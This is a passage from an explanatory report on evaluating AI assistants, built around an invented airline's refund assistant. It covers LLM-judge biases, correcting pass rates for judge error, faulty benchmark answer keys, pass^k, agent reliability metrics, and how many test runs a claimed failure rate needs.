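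How to combine results from repeated runs depends on the requirement. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a response must use the data format JSON, and a single violation fails the test. In another, the response should be polite, and a majority of polite runs is enough. The invented airline might require the correct refund in all five runs but a friendly tone in at least three. If each run has an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement, the assistant passes the refund test 59% of the time and the tone test 99% of the time.

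Dobslaw and colleagues examined three popular open-source testing tools, Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard. None could combine the results of repeated runs of the same input, so developers using them in 2025 had to write their own code to do so.

### Human graders and shifting criteria

Qualified people disagree when scoring answers, even though testers often treat human judgment as the standard for other scoring methods. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys graded 341 rubric items from 45 model answers to legal research questions. On average, an attorney matched the majority verdict on 83.4% of the items.

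Scorers' numbers can differ more than their opinions do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators scored analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases from 1 to 5. Their agreement on comprehensiveness was barely above chance, at 0.09, yet all three ranked the three tested set-ups in the same order. The invented airline would probably get steadier results by asking scorers whether a refusal named the fare rule than by asking them to rate its clarity out of five.

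Human graders also change their standards as they grade. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in 2024, after studying how practitioners used a tool for building automatic graders. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them discover what their criteria are.

A specialist at the invented airline might accept the first 20 refusals that quote the fare rule in full, then read one that explains the rule in a sentence and start marking the long quotations down. If she graded last month's assistant first and this month's second, the new version may look worse because she became stricter. The airline could let its specialists revise the rubric on a practice batch, then freeze the wording and have them grade answers from both versions of the assistant in shuffled order. If the rubric changes again, the old labels no longer match it, and neither does any LLM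 judge that the airline validated against them.

### Biases of LLM judges

An LLM judge can grade thousands of conversations overnight. Judges either choose the better of two answers or grade each answer separately, and both methods have known biases.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They showed each judge the same pair of answers in both orders. This is a metamorphic test, because swapping the answers should not change which one wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, but Qwen 3 8B favoured one of them about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a strong position bias but reproduced their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, so running them twice on the same input would not have revealed the bias.

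Early judges were known for preferring longer answers, but that bias has faded. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Judges' preference for their own answers has persisted. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and found that the effect of length had weakened while self-preference had grown stronger. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, also of 20 models, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased. The airline would be wise to choose a judge that doesn't come from the developer of its assistant's model.

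Judges can be too lenient as well. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges and human clinicians assessed whether 50 answers to medical questions showed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. Adding more judges didn't help, because they tended to err in the same direction.

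### How well judges agree with people

Raw agreement between a judge and a person includes some agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Two recent studies compared a judge's agreement with people to the agreement among the people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used six annotators, who labelled whether model responses broke rules in a rubric. Legal Research Bench used the three attorneys:

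| Study and unit | Judge with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| EUDAIMONIA, one rule | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 |
| Legal Research Bench, one rubric item | κ = 0.71 to 0.73 (three judges) | 83.4%, κ = 0.64 |
| Legal Research Bench, whole answer | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 | 87.9%, κ = 0.74 |

In Legal Research Bench, the human figures compare each attorney with the majority. The judges performed about as well as one person in all three rows. Agreement was higher in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol judged factual answers from four models. It matched human labels in 90 to 93% of cases, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88, and its estimates of the models' scores differed from the human ones by 1.4 percentage points on average.

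These are good results for questions with fairly definite answers. In the study of human rights cases, the judges' scores agreed with one another much more than the annotators' did, but correlated only weakly with the annotators' average (0.16 to 0.33). The annotators agreed so little on some scores that no judge could have matched them closely, but the judges evidently shared a standard that differed from the annotators'.

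Raw agreement is most misleading when failures are rare. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a check in which a judge matched the researchers' labels on 102 of 105 responses (97%) by labelling every response faithful. It missed all three that were not. Chance agreement was also 97%, so kappa was zero. If the invented assistant fails once in 1,000 conversations, a judge that approves everything will agree with the specialists 99.9% of the time.

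Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, had kappas near 0.48. Ties probably account for part of the gap between the two measures, because the agreement figure excludes pairs that people had scored as equal. With two evenly balanced options, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A judge's results on one benchmark were also a poor guide to its results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. The airline therefore has to validate its judge on its own conversations.

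### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

To validate a judge, the airline asks specialists to label a sample of conversations and then measures two kinds of agreement. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that the judge accepts. Specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these two numbers to correct the judge's pass rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

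Let θ be the true share of good answers and p the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts good answers at the rate q₁ and bad ones at the rate 1 − q₀, so

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the invented airline's judge accepts 99% of good answers and rejects 60% of bad ones. If it passes 95% of the test conversations, the true pass rate is (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.59, or about 93.2%. Of 1,000 conversations, about 932 are good, and the judge accepts 923 of them. It also accepts 27 of the 68 bad ones, for a total of 950, so the airline would report 50 failures when there were 68.

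This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true pass rate of about 97.6%. The raw score is too high below that rate and too low above it. If the assistant really fails once in 1,000 conversations, the judge passes only 98.9%, because it wrongly rejects about ten good answers for every bad answer in the sample. The apparent failure rate is then more than ten times the true one.

In that situation, the formula isn't precise enough to support the airline's main claim. To estimate the failure rate to within 0.05 percentage points, the airline would need to know the judge's sensitivity to within about 0.03 points, which would take roughly 400,000 labelled good answers. It should keep the state check for refund amounts and use the judge for questions such as whether refusals were clear, where an error of a few percentage points matters less.

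### When the correction becomes unstable

The formula's denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J and measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. The correction multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by 1/J, so an error of one point becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.59 and ten points when J is 0.1. At J = 0, the judge accepts bad answers as often as good ones, and no formula can recover the true rate. The correction can also give impossible rates. If this judge passed 99.5% of conversations, the formula would put the true rate at 100.8%. Lee and colleagues cap such values at 100%.

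Uncertainty about the judge's own error rates adds to the problem. With n judged test conversations, m₀ labelled bad answers and m₁ labelled good ones, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Suppose the airline's judge grades 1,000 conversations, and the specialists label 50 bad answers and 150 good ones. The corrected pass rate is then 93.2%, give or take about 3.7 points at 95% confidence. If the specialists had instead graded 200 randomly chosen conversations without using the judge, the margin would have been about 3.5 points, so the judge would have added cost without improving precision. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of conversations, the margin would narrow only to about 3.0 points. Lee and colleagues work out the conditions under which a judge does better than human grading alone, and a weak judge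 of a fairly reliable assistant may not meet them.

They also propose labelling different numbers of good and bad answers. Testers first label about ten of each to get rough error rates, then label more of whichever kind contributes most to the variance. For the airline's judge, that means labelling almost three good answers for each bad one, because the term for good answers carries more weight when most answers are good. Bad answers will still be harder to find, and the specialists may have to search through suspicious conversations to get 50.

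A judge's error rates can change with the model being tested, so measuring them once and reusing them, as companies will be tempted to do, can give wrong results. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the proportion of good answers changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether they stay the same when the model under test changes. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, too low to distinguish from zero. In one comparison, reusing the error rates gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate.

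In one of Fiedler's simulations, reusing a correction was worse than making none. Another method, a form of prediction-powered inference, adjusts the human-labelled results by the difference between the judge's scores on the test set and on the labelled sample. It performed better with weak judges, but it generally needs fresh labels for each model. The invented airline should therefore have its specialists label a new sample whenever it considers changing the assistant's model, even if the judge stays the same.

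### Errors in the answer keys

Even an oracle that compares answers perfectly will give the wrong verdict if the stored answer is wrong. If the specialists get one stored refund in 100 wrong, a perfect assistant will appear to fail in ten of 1,000 conversations, which is ten times the airline's limit.

In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a public customer service benchmark, a simulated customer asks an agent to change flights, add bags or pay compensation. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 50 of these tasks and corrected the answer keys of 24. One key required the agent to send a customer $150 for a delay, although the policy allowed compensation only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking. Another charged the customer for two bags that should have been free. Several accepted only one order of steps when others were equally valid. The simulated customer's instructions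 also lacked necessary detail in 31 tasks, such as which of two credit cards to use.

The team estimated that these faults limited scores to about 70%. On the revised tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%, which reversed their ranking. The revision also made the instructions clearer, so the new answer keys don't account for all of the gain.

The 24 corrections vary in seriousness. At least one only removed unnecessary searches and a calculation, which would hardly affect the verdict of an oracle that checks the final booking. Another is debatable because the new key has the agent cancel a reservation because a customer says someone approved it by phone. A tester worried about fraud might prefer the old key, in which the agent stopped after looking up the reservation. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* takes the more cautious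 approach of dropping the problematic tasks, leaving 26 of the 50.

Benchmarks with questions that are harder to check also contain errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that the June version corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

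Correcting a benchmark's errors affects model rankings to widely varying degrees. When researchers corrected part of a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the old one (*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026)). On GSM8K, the Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second after flawed questions were fixed. But in *From Small to Large* (2026), removing 125 suspect medical questions raised the accuracy of all 12 models by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. Closely matched models are the most likely to swap places, since a few wrong answer keys can shift their scores by more than the gap between them. The errors distort measured failure rates whether or not the ranking changes.

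### When strong models disagree with the key

Checking every answer key by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers use disagreement with strong models to decide which ones to check. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. The researchers resolved 63 of these disagreements, and the key was wrong every time. The models were right on 61 of the 63. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other. The remaining six disagreements are unresolved.

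The method was much worse at finding all the errors. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions. The 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys, so relying on unanimity would have missed the other 51 (60%). Models may reproduce a wrong key if they saw it in training. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, suggests memorisation as one explanation for why models give the keyed answer to a faulty question.

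Other studies have found disputed keys to be right much more often. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions in a harder version of MMLU that all 37 models tested were marked wrong on. Most of the keys were correct. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, and on six of those the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it looks, because models make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both missed a question about an image, they picked the same wrong option in 64 to 74% of cases, compared with the 26 to 27% expected if the errors were unrelated. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 science questions, and the researchers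 traced four of these errors to shared habits. On one question, all four models gave an energy per mole, as chemists usually do, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, so the question could equally be considered badly worded.

When models unanimously disagree with an answer key, their disagreement is stronger evidence that the key is wrong if they are rarely wrong together. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and the models unanimously disagree with 40% of those. If they also unanimously disagree with one correct key in 1,000, about 89% of the disputed keys will be wrong. On harder questions, they might unanimously disagree with 3% of the correct keys, and then only about 21% of the disputed keys will be wrong. Strong models rarely miss a sound MMLU question together, which may explain why Yue and Vance found so few correct keys among their disputed questions.

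Medical questions seem to be closer to the second case. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13 to 22% of the unanimous answers on three medical benchmarks didn't match the answer key, although some of those keys may be wrong too. *From Small to Large* found 107 medical questions that all 12 of its models missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models agreed on another answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the questions without seeing the models' answers or which group a question came from, and it flagged 59 of the 94. Because it is also a language model, it may share the other models' mistakes. The researchers released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

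An independent source has to settle each dispute. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) treats unanimous disagreement with a key as grounds for reviewing it, but not as evidence that it is wrong. Its manual check of three disputed questions found independent evidence that the key was wrong in only one.

The invented airline could run three models from different developers on its test conversations and select those where all three give the same refund but the stored answer differs. A specialist who has seen neither figure then works out the refund from the written policy. If the policy supports both amounts, the test should accept either until the airline clarifies the rule. The specialist should also check a random sample of undisputed conversations, mixed in with the disputed ones, because the models will agree with some wrong stored answers.

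## Repeating each test to measure consistency

After checking its scoring, the invented airline can run the tests. An assistant that handles a refund correctly once may still fail on the next attempt, so testers repeat each test and report up to three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

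### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. Testers don't know p, only that c of their n runs succeeded. They can use these estimators, provided n is at least k:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the airline runs one conversation ten times and the assistant succeeds in eight. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten runs. Both runs succeeded in 28 of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Both failed in one pair, so the estimate of pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%.

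Squaring the observed success rate, which gives 64% for pass^2, is simpler but overestimates pass^2 on average. For example, if an assistant succeeds half the time, its true pass^2 is 25%. In two runs, it succeeds twice with probability 25% and exactly once with probability 50%. Squaring the observed rate gives 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the estimates average 37.5%. The estimator above gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so its estimates average 25%, the true value.

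A benchmark's pass^k is the average of the pass^k values for its tasks. Testers have to calculate it task by task because two systems with the same overall accuracy can have very different pass^k values.

### Two assistants with the same accuracy

The two assistants compared earlier, both 90% accurate, show how far apart the values can be. The steady one always fails the same tenth of its tasks, while the erratic one succeeds nine times in ten on every task:

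| | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

The erratic assistant is better for work that someone can easily check and repeat. A programmer with a good set of tests could ask it for eight versions of a program and keep one that passes. The steady assistant would fail on the same tasks in eight attempts as in one.

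The steady assistant is better for unsupervised work, but only if people know which tasks not to give it. Otherwise it makes as many mistakes as the erratic assistant, and its mistakes harm the same kinds of customers every time.

Pass^8 matters even for a single customer, because customers can come back. If the erratic assistant has a 10% chance of paying a refund that the policy forbids each time a customer asks, a customer who asks eight times has a 57% chance of getting it at least once.

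### τ-bench and its successors

The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark whose faulty answer keys were discussed earlier. Shunyu Yao and colleagues released it in June 2024 with one set of tasks for an airline and another for an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy as it reads and changes a database. The agent passes if the database ends up in the expected state. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

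Because a language model plays the customer, both sides of the conversation can vary between runs. An assistant may fail one run because the simulated customer left out a detail. The invented airline could replay a fixed script to remove this variation, but the script would stop making sense as soon as its assistant asked an unexpected question.

Scores on the benchmark's successors vary widely by subject. The best telecom support score on LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page is 95.3%, and Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, scores 94.7%. Aleph Alpha reports that the same model scores 76.7% on airline tasks, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on the newer banking tasks, so an airline would learn little from the telecom score.

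These figures are plain success rates. Steel, which also keeps a leaderboard, marks GLM-5's 63.2% as pass^1, the single-run score. None of the figures gives the chance that a model would complete the same task eight times in a row, which the benchmark's designers introduced pass^k to measure.

### Twelve metrics for agent reliability

Pass^k covers only whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured several other aspects of an agent's behaviour. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control assess reliability, and found four recurring concerns. These are consistency (does the system behave the same way each time?), robustness (does it cope when conditions change?), predictability (can it tell when it is likely to fail?) and safety (how bad are its failures?). They turned the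 four into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | Similarity between runs in the mix of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative spread in cost, time and similar quantities |
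| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio after paraphrasing |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful task had higher stated confidence than a failed one |
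| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations in tasks that had any |

The formula for outcome consistency comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The variance peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Over five runs, a task scores 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Five failures also score 1, so a high score may mean only that the agent fails consistently. The steady assistant above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64.

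An early preprint of the paper got this calculation wrong. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the preprint used a version of the variance meant for estimating a population from a sample. This gave every task with mixed results a negative score, which the software raised to zero. A task with four successes in five runs was therefore rated no more consistent than one with three. Four readers spotted the error, and the final version corrects it.

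The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it would average 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three, because successes and failures often split unevenly in a short series. Two agents' scores are comparable only if both had the same number of runs.

The two action metrics can differ sharply. Suppose the invented assistant looks up the booking, checks the policy and pays the refund on one run, but checks the policy before looking up the booking on the next. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the score for types of action is 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. This difference might not matter to the airline unless an auditor had to confirm that the assistant always checked a customer's identity before opening a booking.

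The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit general-purpose agents, which have no agreed definition of failure and no fixed mix of requests. The invented airline has written down a definition of failure and a mix of requests for its refund assistant, so it can use the traditional definition as well as these metrics.

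### Results for 15 models

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that had passed an earlier check for errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which an agent browses the web, reads files and reasons through several steps to reach a short answer. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. They also gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, injected tool faults, changed data formats, and asked each agent after it had finished how confident it was.

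Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the period. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The team suggests that τ-bench's narrower set of possible actions may make consistent behaviour easier.

Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages give corrected scores for the 26 τ-bench tasks:

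| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Prompt robustness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

These accuracies and consistency scores fit three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. For example, 62 successes in 78 runs is 79.5%. Assuming three runs, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. Accuracy almost quadrupled between the oldest model and the newest, mostly because consistent failures became consistent successes. The number of tasks with mixed results fell by only two, which could be chance. For GPT-5.5, the same figures give a pass^2 of about 73%.

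On both benchmarks, agents chose similar types of action on each run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Spending also varied considerably between runs, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to budget.

Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well but varied more on paraphrases. In the tracker's main table, prompt robustness ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to a completely different web search. In customer service, only a few actions make sense, so a misreading changes less of what the agent does. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score for prompt robustness shows a weakness of the metric, because the model did as badly on the paraphrases as on the originals.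 The ratio also compares totals, so an agent that passes different tasks after rewording can still score 1.

Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate but not consistently better at telling which tasks they have failed. This second ability, called discrimination, improved on τ-bench but stalled and sometimes got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the tracker's main table has an accuracy of 80.0% but a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The invented airline could not safely let such an agent decide which refunds a human should check.

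Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund. The airline worries about these errors most.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover a narrow range of work and that another harness might give different results. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, and a language model judged the safety violations. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy. For the final version, they blocked three ways agents could have found GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them and copies on the web.

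The test of tool faults may have been easier than it sounds. The researchers injected faults into 20% of tool calls, but in the paper's pseudocode, the software around the tool makes up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passes the fault to the agent. If the experiment worked that way, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) left the agent with a fault to handle, which would help explain the high scores.

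### Whether capability makes the metrics redundant

One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can be certain of every answer without being overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds for a perfectly accurate model, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks. As long as agents make mistakes, two equally accurate ones can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic assistants do.

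Recent results support the reply for general office work. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent on the ShellBench benchmark completed 62.5% of its 100 chores, which include reconciling expenses.

The objection is stronger for narrow jobs that models already do well, because high accuracy limits how inconsistent the outcomes can be. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but at 99% it can't fall below 0.96. An airline whose assistant is right 99.9% of the time would learn almost nothing from its consistency score. It would still want to know whether the ten wrong refunds a week affect customers at random or always the same kind of customer, and a breakdown by type of request would show that better.

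Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. They recommend dropping or reweighting metrics that don't suit the job. The required level of reliability also depends on supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

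### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released on 24 November 2026, tests reliability on questions that most people find easy. It has 544 prompts, some with pictures, in families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. On the strictest measure, family pass^4, a model must answer all four prompts correctly on all four runs, so one mistake in 16 answers fails the family.

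The researchers tested 18 models. The top five got 96 to 98% of single answers right, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score, family pass^4. On the lenient score, which required one success in four runs, they reached 100%, so they evidently could do the tasks, but not consistently. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst.

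If a model were right 97% of the time on every prompt, with independent errors, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The top models averaged 85.8%, so their errors cluster in certain families. Many of these families involve pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

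The way the designers chose the questions limits what these scores can show. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. This suits a benchmark meant to separate strong models, since a question that every model always answers correctly can't distinguish between them, but it means the scores measure performance on questions already known to cause trouble.

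Suppose the designers had started with 1,000 easy questions and discarded 900 because the five models answered them correctly every time. A new model that failed on 10% of the remaining 100 would have failed on ten of the original 1,000, or 1%, assuming it got all the discarded ones right. The best model failed on roughly one in 13 families of questions, all built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, but Rojas describes this as one easy question in 13. Nobody can work out the failure rate on easy questions in general without knowing how many the designers discarded.

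The filter could also affect the rankings. Any of the five models would be at a disadvantage on questions chosen partly because it had failed them, and newer models that inherited its weaknesses might be too. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower conclusion that models with nearly perfect single-run scores can still be inconsistent on simple questions.

The invented airline would have the same problem if it built its tests only from customer complaints. Those tests would help compare two versions of the assistant, but they would greatly exaggerate its failure rate.

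### Choosing the number of runs

NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the team behind the study of 15 models, urged the agency to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare a failure the testers want to catch. If the invented assistant fails a particular conversation half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails one time in ten, five runs have only a 41% chance, and the airline needs 29 runs to reach 95%.

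Running every conversation 29 times would be wasteful. The airline could run each one three times, then add more runs where the results differ or a mistake would be especially serious. It should use the extra runs only to investigate those conversations, because including them in the overall failure rate would give too much weight to the troublesome cases. More runs also can't make up for too few conversations, since repeating 50 conversations 20 times each doesn't show how the system would handle a fifty-first kind of request.

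The value of k should reflect how people use the system. If customers who dislike an answer typically try again twice, pass^3 is more informative than pass^8. A very large k adds little, because it only restates the failure rate in a way that sounds alarming. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 attempts, exactly the airline's limit, would have a pass^1000 of about 37%.

The airline should use the same settings as in production and spread the runs over several days and times of day, because server load can change the answers.

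### Choosing the variants

Repeating identical messages shows how much the assistant varies by itself. To see how it copes with the variety of real requests, the airline also has to change the messages and the conditions:

| Variant | Example for the invented airline | What can go wrong with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "I would like a refund for my cancelled flight" becomes "flight cancelled, refund pls" | The new wording adds a hint or loses a fact |
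| Format | The booking tool returns "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" | The new format is ambiguous, as 03/04/2026 would be |
| Order | The customer gives the booking number last instead of first | The order carried meaning, as when a later rule overrides an earlier one |
| Tool fault | The payment tool times out | The correct outcome changes, perhaps to a handover to staff |

A language model can easily write paraphrases, but a person should check them. One example in the study by Rabanser and colleagues asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. GPT-4o's paraphrase mentions France and asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. A better result on this version would therefore not show that the agent is sensitive to wording.

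The researchers wrote paraphrases at four levels, from swapped synonyms to messages with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They used the last kind for their main results because real users type that way. The airline could base its paraphrases on how its own customers write, including those who write in a second language or put three questions in one message.

Some of the most important faults are specific to the application. In the study's pseudocode, a call that ends in a fault never reaches the tool, so no action occurs. But in real payment systems, a refund can go through even though its confirmation is lost, and an assistant that tries again may then pay the customer twice. The airline should simulate this case and check the payment records for a second refund.

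Testing every combination of five wordings, three formats and three orders, each with and without a tool fault, means 90 combinations, or 450 runs of each conversation at five runs per combination. Changing one thing at a time takes only ten versions and 50 runs, and makes it clear which change caused a failure. But it misses failures that happen only when two things change at once, such as a vaguely worded request followed by a timeout. The airline could look for those by using random combinations of variants in some runs, and record each combination so that an engineer can repeat any run that fails.

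## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

The invented airline claims that its assistant makes a wrong refund decision in at most one of every 1,000 conversations. Suppose it tests 500 conversations and finds no wrong decisions. An assistant at the limit would pass that test 61% of the time, and one that failed twice as often would still pass 37% of the time. The airline needs many more tests, and it has to consider whether they are independent.

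### The rule of three

If an assistant fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The airline wants n to be large enough that an assistant over the limit would rarely get through. By convention, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, so the airline sets

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

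p ≈ 3 / n

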